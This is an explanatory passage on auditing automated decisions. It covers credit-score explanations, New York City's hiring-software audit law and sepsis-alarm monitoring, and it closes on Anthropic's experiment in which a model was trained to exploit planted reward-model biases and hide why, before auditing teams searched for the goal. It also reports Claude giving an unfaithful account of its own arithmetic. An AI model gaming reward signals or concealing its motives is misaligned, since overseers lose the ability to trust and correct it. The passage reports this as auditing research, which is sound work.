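Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of input i, B is the set of inputs already replaced when i is replaced, and v is the number of points lost so far. The sum runs over all n! orders. The values always add up to the difference between the two applicants, here 45 points. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values or exploits the model's structure.

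An explanation based on these values would name the missed payment as the main reason for the refusal. That is a reasonable way to divide the blame, but it would mislead the applicant about what to do. Without the missed payment, the deduction for the recent move would apply, so she would have 45 points and still fail. The explanation might lead her to expect her 20 points back, for a passing score of 55.

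### The smallest change that would reverse the outcome

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant how her data would have had to differ for her to get the contract. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can give such an explanation without revealing how its model works. This kind of explanation is also the closest match to the CJEU's suggestion about changes in a person's data.

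The task is to find an altered set of data, x′, that is as close as possible to the real data, x, and still passes:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 50

The function d measures how far apart the two sets are. For this applicant, an income of €2,000 is enough, because it removes 15 points of deductions and brings her to exactly 50. The company could therefore write to her, "If you had earned €100 more a month, we would have accepted you."

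It is equally true that she would have had 65 points on her present income if she had missed no payment and had lived at her address for a full year. Which change is smaller depends on d, and therefore on how the company weighs €100 of income against a missed payment and four months at an address. The mathematics does not fix those weights, so a company could choose them in a way that lets it mention in its letters only the reasons it is happy to discuss.

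The sentence about her income would also not tell her that the missed payment had counted against her. If the credit agency had recorded that payment as missed by mistake, she would have no reason to dispute it. A single counterfactual may show how a change in her data would alter the result, as the CJEU suggested, but it fails the Court's main test if she cannot understand which data the company used. The company would do better to list every item that lowered her score and add at least two counterfactuals.

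### How often explanation methods disagree

A simpler method removes one deduction at a time from the applicant's real file and notes how much her score rises. All the figures below describe the same applicant and the same score:

| Method | Income | Missed payment | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference applicant with no deductions | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Shapley values, reference applicant who also has a low income | 0 | 20 | 10 |
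| Removing one deduction at a time | 15 | 10 | 0 |

Shapley values rank the missed payment first, while the simpler method ranks income first. Changing the reference applicant removes income from the explanation. The arithmetic in every row is correct, but each method measures something different, and an applicant who receives only one row will probably take it for the complete explanation.

Explanations of real models often conflict too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two explanations. They used the answers to build six measures, such as whether two methods pick the same most important inputs, rank them in the same order, and agree on whether each input raised or lowered the result. They then applied six popular explanation methods to models trained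 on four datasets, including COMPAS records from Florida and German loan applications, and found that the methods often disagreed. When shown conflicting explanations, many data scientists fell back on rules of thumb, such as trusting a method they already knew.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may answer different questions. But a company could run several methods and send the customer whichever result embarrasses it least, and she could not tell. An authority that checks explanations should therefore ask which method and reference applicant the company used, and whether it chose them before the complaint arrived.

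### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use readable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler account must be wrong in some cases. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. On the Florida data, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

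This argument is strong for credit scoring, because the data usually consist of a modest number of meaningful facts about a person. The invented phone score fits into a short table, from which an applicant can work out the counterfactuals and the shared deduction. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, so a company with a rule this short could probably satisfy the Court by sending the applicant the rule and her own data.

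A readable scoring rule leaves some problems unsolved. The Shapley values and the counterfactual gave conflicting explanations of a score that anyone can read, so a company that sends a summary instead of the rule still has to choose what to include. Some companies will also resist publishing a simple rule, because competitors could copy it and applicants could tailor their answers to it. Systems that work with images or free text cannot be reduced to a comparably short list of rules. A readable system can also be biased, as Amsterdam's Smart Check was despite being designed to be readable.

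### What one explanation cannot show

A true and complete explanation of one refusal contains almost nothing about how the system treats other people. Suppose 1,000 people under 30 and 1,000 older people apply for the phone contract, and 300 of the younger group but 60 of the older group have moved in the past year. The rule about addresses then applies to the younger group five times as often. Every refused applicant could receive an accurate and complete letter that mentions the recent move, and none would learn of this pattern from it.

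Collecting the letters would help only a little, because the people who ask for an explanation are not a random sample. They tend to have the time and confidence to complain, and applicants the company accepted have no reason to write. An auditor needs the records of both accepted and refused applicants to compare how the system treats different groups.

The expert in Vienna came close to asking for such records. The list of scores from the months around CK's assessment was meant to test whether the explanation given to her was true, but it would also have let her compare her result with other customers' results. The law also protects those customers' data, so under the CJEU's ruling an authority or a court would have to see the list first and decide how much of it, if any, to pass on to her.

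## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law forbids employers to screen candidates with certain software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It also requires some employers to publish a comparison of how the software treated applicants, which a rejected applicant usually can't find out otherwise. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

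### What employers must do

The law applies to software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend candidates, if the employer relies on it heavily enough. It covers every stage of hiring and promotion, including programs that only sort résumés. It does not cover programs that search for people who have not yet applied, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

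The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and the detailed rule that followed in 2023 require an employer to renew the audit every year and post a summary on its website. The summary gives the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the software and which qualifications or characteristics the software will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

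The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The employer is liable, not the vendor that built the software. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, but the city doesn't license or approve auditors.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and a program picks 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interviews:

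| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Selected | 200 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 15% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 |

As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb is called the four-fifths rule, though it is not the legal test for discrimination. In the example, the ratio for women is below 0.8. It would have been exactly 0.8 if the program had picked eight more women, raising their selection rate to 16%.

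Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or of 0.3, and keep using the software, as long as doing so does not break other laws against discrimination.

Auditors must calculate the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A hypothetical audit of "culture fit" scores in the city's rule shows why the combinations matter. The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women. However, the sample includes just 12 Asian women, and two more high scores among them would raise their ratio to 0.56. Because ratios for small groups are so unstable, an auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

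If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, women are interviewed at one ninth of the men's rate.

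### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The rule defines this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a program's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight is therefore exempt, so one company may need an audit while another using the same program does not. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public consultation which found that industry lobbying shaped this definition.

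Wright and colleagues studied the law's early results by having 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

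The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have sent notices by email, and others may have decided they were exempt. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

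One company replied that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers who avoided the software even though nobody was enforcing the law. Some audits may therefore be missing because the law led employers to stop using the software. Whether applicants gained depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and employers do not have to publish any figures about those recruiters.

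### How much the published figures reveal

In the reports that the Cornell project found, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, and a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

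Both collections probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in court. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing an audit at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Private lawsuits over hiring software continue, but the risk of federal enforcement may have fallen. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo from June 2026 argued against enforcement based on unequal outcomes.

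Missing data make the figures even less certain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Suppose another 200 people in the example above had not stated their sex. If all of them were women and the program rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 120 out of 1,000, or 12%, and their ratio would fall to 0.6. If the program selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.6. Under deliberately extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The share drops to 28% if the missing applicants are assumed to be spread across the groups in the same way as the others.

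Some audits contain little information about the employer that posts them. An auditor may pool data from several companies that use the same program, and readers often could not tell how much came from that employer. The rule also allows test data when real data are too scarce, and 16% of the audit reports used them. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios did not describe the software.

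### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and rechecked the department's review of 32 companies.

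The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason may be that callers could not get through to it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring software never reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants who receive no notice may also not know they have anything to complain about. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law.

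The department had found one problem at the 32 companies, where the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations. These potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had published the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had posted an audit, so the comparison shows how carefully the department read audits but does not cover employers that posted none.

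The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. An employer that ignores the law and publishes nothing would therefore still face little risk of enforcement.

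The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plan for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. Scarce resources are now a weaker excuse for not enforcing Local Law 144, but it is unclear whether the department has fined anyone under it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper in 2025.

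### Audits as cover

Critics fear that "audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes software look safe without holding anyone responsible, is worse than having no audit. Gerchick and colleagues found claims that fit this description. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. A vendor announced that its audit ensured its screening was free of "any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger audits, but the team published its data so that others can check the findings.

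Auditors have their own complaints about the law. Employers mostly lease their software, so the vendor holds the model and the training data, and the employer who hires the auditor cannot grant access to them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rule leaves auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rule also sets no standard for good test data, and the city forbids auditors to estimate an applicant's missing race or sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's problems. They work for Eticas, a firm that built software for these audits, so they stand to gain if such laws are improved and copied.

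The law discourages employers from publishing poor audit results, because doing so exposes them to lawsuits and declaring themselves exempt has so far carried little risk. As a possible remedy, Wright and colleagues mention legal protection for employers that publish. Lawyers at DLA Piper advise employers not to assume that an audit supplied by a vendor meets the legal requirements.

Defenders of auditing reply that the law is badly designed and a better one would produce better audits. Wright and colleagues would cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight an employer claims to give it, and would set a minimum ratio. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before using the software, and the city to keep all audits in one public place. The evidence mostly supports the defenders. More than half of the audits found a ratio below 0.8,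 but the law attached no consequence to these disparities. Even under a better law, though, an auditor would be at fault for passing a tool without knowing the race or sex of most applicants, and a minimum ratio would give companies a stronger motive to choose data that makes their software look fair.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes how other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whereas New York City's law only requires them to measure such effects. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not audits, although its courts may consider an employer's bias tests.

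### What the audits do not examine

Local Law 144 does not require auditors to check whether the software can identify good workers. A program that picked applicants at random would get impact ratios close to 1 in any large group, even though it would ignore their abilities. As in Amsterdam, a tool can also look fair by one measure and unfair by another. The law does not require auditors to report error rates, and an auditor who knows only whom the software selected can't tell how many capable people it rejected in each group.

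The law does not require the audit to examine which facts about a person the software uses, or whether any of them is a proxy for race or sex. Employers must separately disclose the type and source of the data, but only three of the notices that the Cornell students found mentioned the types of data.

The required comparison also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An auditor could have calculated every ratio that New York requires without noticing the age-based rejections.

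## A hospital's sepsis alarm: watching a system after it is switched on

A hospital can check whether its sepsis software was right because it eventually finds out which patients developed sepsis, whereas an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Yet hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm that was much less accurate in outside tests than its developer had reported.

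The alarm is for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to mistake for something else. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

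### The 2021 test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

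Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising cases that clinicians have already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

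A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients supports this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had been tested or treated for sepsis. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* puts the model's accuracy at 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture.

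Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which covers every possible threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed in the study. Catching those 183 patients is a real benefit, but it amounts to one patient for every 38 alerts.

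### The arithmetic of alarms

The Michigan counts imply a detection rate of 33% and a false positive rate of 17%. For 1,000 patients, 70 of whom have sepsis, those rates give:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only about 13% of the alerts are correct, so staff examine roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis. Sepsis, like fraud among Amsterdam's welfare applicants, is rare enough that false alerts outnumber true ones. If sepsis were half as common, the same alarm would produce about 12 true and 164 false alerts, so only 7% of its alerts would be correct. A hospital therefore cannot assume that another hospital's figures apply to its own patients.

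Staff who see mostly false alerts may stop responding to them. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the same commentary, which attributes this partly to workload.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees and lets a hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Three studies from 2026 tested it:

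- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version silently at Mass General Brigham, meaning that clinicians did not see the scores.
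- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined silent scores from the unadjusted version at Tufts Medicine.

| Study | Stays | AUC per stay | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 11% |
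| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The shares in the last column also depend on each study's alert threshold. The new version is clearly better. On the same patients at the four health systems, the original had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84. But according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new version.

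The results also confirm that performance depends on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. The new version gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. This removed 30% of the cases at Michigan, so an alarm that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases there.

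The number of sepsis cases depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same stays and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions.

The AUC also depends on whether it is calculated per stay or per prediction. An AUC per stay uses one score for each patient, usually the highest, whereas a clinician has to respond to alerts as they come. When Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether the latest scores correctly predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing the alarm for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for alert overload, reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. In the other two studies, the AUC for individual predictions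 over similar periods was 0.75 to 0.85. Tufts had not adjusted the model, which may explain part of the difference.

None of the three studies measured whether the alarm saves lives. A rival system from Johns Hopkins, which nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design, was associated with lower sepsis mortality in a multisite trial, so a sepsis alarm can probably help.

### Monitoring the alarm, step by step

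A test at launch soon goes out of date, so a hospital has to keep measuring. Most of this work is functionality monitoring, in the terms of Rao and colleagues. For a sepsis alarm it could run as follows:

1. The software logs every score with its inputs, the time, the model's version and any alert that staff saw.
2. Each week an analyst compares the distribution of inputs and scores with a baseline, such as the first three months of use. This gives the earliest warning, because it does not require knowing who fell ill.
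3. After patients leave, the hospital labels each stay as sepsis or not, using one fixed definition.
4. The analyst calculates detection and false positive rates for each group of patients. At Tufts, the model wrongly flagged 12% of all patients without sepsis, but 32% of those over 69 and under 1% of those younger than 34.
5. The hospital sets limits in advance that trigger a review. A sample plan in *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, calls for quarterly checks and a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10%.
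6. A named person or committee decides whether to change the threshold, retrain the model or switch it off.

### Measuring drift

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly drift can make an alarm go off too often. In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alert counts from Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before each system's first case, 9.4% of patients (953 of 10,159) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after it, 20.5% did (1,363 of 6,634).

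One common measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the scores into bands and compares each band's share of patients now, a, with its share in the baseline, b:

PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a/b)

The sum runs over all bands, and a PSI of 0 means that nothing has changed. With just two bands, patients with and without an alert, the pandemic figures give:

- Alert: (0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205/0.094) ≈ 0.087
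- No alert: (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795/0.906) ≈ 0.015

The PSI is therefore about 0.10. In the eight weeks before the first case, no two weeks differed by more than about 0.001, so an analyst who calculated the index weekly would have noticed the change.

The index cannot identify the cause. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the share with an alert would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, and the study did not measure whether they were correct. The index can also miss drift. If a new illness produces the same vital signs as sepsis but needs different treatment, the scores may keep their old distribution while their meaning changes.

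### Outcomes that arrive late or change

The hospital needs patients' outcomes to measure accuracy, and it may have to wait days or weeks for a patient's stay to end. A model can therefore perform badly for some time before the hospital sees it in the figures.

A harder problem is that clinicians act on the alerts. Suppose the alarm correctly flags 23 of 1,000 patients, as in the example above, and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in ten of them. Those ten alerts will be recorded as false, leaving 13 correct alerts and 168 false ones. The share of correct alerts appears to fall from 13% to 7%, and the detection rate from 33% to 22%, even though the alerts helped prevent sepsis. A hospital that relied on these figures alone might switch off a useful system.

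Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured detection rate was off by about 40% and its share of correct alerts by about 65%, although the model itself had not changed. They propose adding the prevented cases back:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + prevented cases / alerts

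In the example this is 13/181 + 10/181, which restores the original 13%. Nobody can count the ten prevented cases, so the hospital has to estimate them from how much more often clinicians have treated patients since the launch and how well the treatment works. That estimate is reliable only if the analyst has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, which no test can confirm. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a score that changes every 15 minutes.

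Withholding alerts for a random sample of patients would give cleaner figures, but it could deny those patients timely care. A silent trial before launch avoids that risk, though it cannot measure how the alarm performs once staff respond to it.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The definition used in the four-system study counts a patient as septic only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction even if the doctor was only being cautious. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but sepsis rates at the four systems did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

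### Repeated checks and false warnings

Frequent checks increase the chance of a false warning that the model has deteriorated. Suppose a weekly test has a 5% chance of giving one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false warning in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Testing each age group separately raises that chance further. A stricter test would produce fewer false warnings but take longer to detect a real decline.

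Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous auditing, and for this they point to "anytime-valid" statistical methods, which keep the overall risk of a false warning below a fixed level no matter how often someone checks.

One such method works like a series of bets. Suppose the hospital requires at least 12% of alerts to be correct. The auditor starts with a balance of 1 and multiplies it by 1.05 after each false alert and by 0.63 after each correct one. As long as the model meets the standard, the balance does not grow on average, because 0.12 × 0.63 + 0.88 × 1.05 is just under 1. The chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, even if the auditor checks it after every alert. If the share of correct alerts drops to 6%, the balance will typically reach 20 after about 160 alerts, and the auditor can warn the hospital.

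Vadlamani and colleagues propose a research direction and have not tested it in a hospital. The bets also depend on correct labels. If successful treatment makes true alerts look false, the balance will grow and the auditor will warn of a problem that does not exist.

### How many hospitals monitor, and what regulators ask

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a federal survey in which 79% of US hospitals that use predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored models after launch, but only 58% said they had done so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know. About half of the invited hospitals responded, and the figures include any kind of check, so a single review may count as much as weekly monitoring. Three quarters of the hospitals held several bodies accountable for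 evaluation, which brings in more expertise but can leave it unclear who may switch a model off.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. It revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. According to National Law Review, supporting time-critical decisions no longer automatically disqualifies software under one of the FDA's criteria. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that software that gives a single recommendation remains a focus of oversight if it predicts a time-critical event. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the functions that the FDA still treats as devices. A sepsis alarm therefore probably still falls under the FDA's authority.

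Only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI tools came with a plan for monitoring them after launch, according to research cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

A separate federal programme certifies health record software. In January 2026 it still required developers to give detailed information about the predictive tools they supply with that software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ASTP/ONC, the office that runs the programme, has proposed abolishing this "model card" requirement to reduce costs, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Without it, hospitals would depend more on their own tests. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models for accuracy and bias.

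## Finding a planted goal in a language model

A hospital can eventually compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient. Auditors can rarely check a language model this way, because it writes about any subject and most of its text has no recorded outcome. They often need to know why the model wrote what it did, which is harder to find out than the reason for a score.

The invented phone score had three inputs and a rule that fits into a table, and Amsterdam's Smart Check added up 15 contributions. A language model takes whatever the user types instead of a fixed list of variables. It calculates each next word using billions of parameters, none of which stands for anything like income or a missed payment. Shapley values could divide an answer among the words of the question, but they would not show what the model did with those words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,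 says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

An auditor can ask the model for its reasons, but the model generates that reply as it does any other text, so the reply may not describe what the model did. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One calculation estimated the size of the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out only its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the usual method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That method is correct, and Claude could have learned to describe it from any textbook, but Claude had not used it here.

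### How the goal got into the model

To test whether auditors can get past such explanations, Anthropic hid a goal in a model and asked teams of researchers to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the experiment.

The goal concerned reward models. Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a second AI system, the reward model, which imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

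1. They trained it on AI-written documents that presented all 52 mistakes as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of them in its answers.
3. They trained it never to reveal why it did so.

The finished model also exploited the five mistakes that the second kind of training had left out. It put chocolate in omelettes, a habit linked to its other odd ones only by the documents' claim that reward models liked them all. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. They could therefore grade the auditors against a known right answer.

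### What the four teams could see

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams that found the planted goal had the model's parameters and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the goal.

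| Tool | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Revealed odd habits, such as chocolate in sushi, but only vague excuses for them |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | Sometimes brought out that it was avoiding the subject of reward models |
| Searching the training data | Found the few documents that listed the 52 mistakes |
| Reading internal features | Pointed to the same documents, and later showed what caused a behaviour |

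Finding the documents was the breakthrough, because a team that had them could read the full list of mistakes or ask the model for everything it had learned about reward models.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. That researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the internal features that became active. One of them was also active on the planted documents. Anthropic later found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that this method can extract knowledge a model is withholding.

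Reading features was more useful in the harder case of an auditor who has only the omelette recipe. A search for similar text returns other recipes, which don't explain the chocolate. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model mistakes. The researchers switched these on and off and confirmed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

The fourth team's failure supports Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough. The team had neither the model's parameters nor its training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two it needed. The success of the plain text search suggests that the data mattered more, at least for this goal. But Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, because there were only four teams and one model.

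### How researchers extract and trace features

A language model processes text in layers. At each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers that measure the activity of its neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated topics, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. They call these patterns features.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the list of activity from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

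h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here h is the activity at one word, each d is a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature at that word. In its standard form, training minimises the error plus a penalty on the strengths:

‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The penalty, whose weight is λ, pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few features explain any one word. An invented case with three neurons shows the idea:

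| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, active on recipes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature B, active on text about reward models | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Activity while the model writes a recipe | 2 | 3 | 2 |

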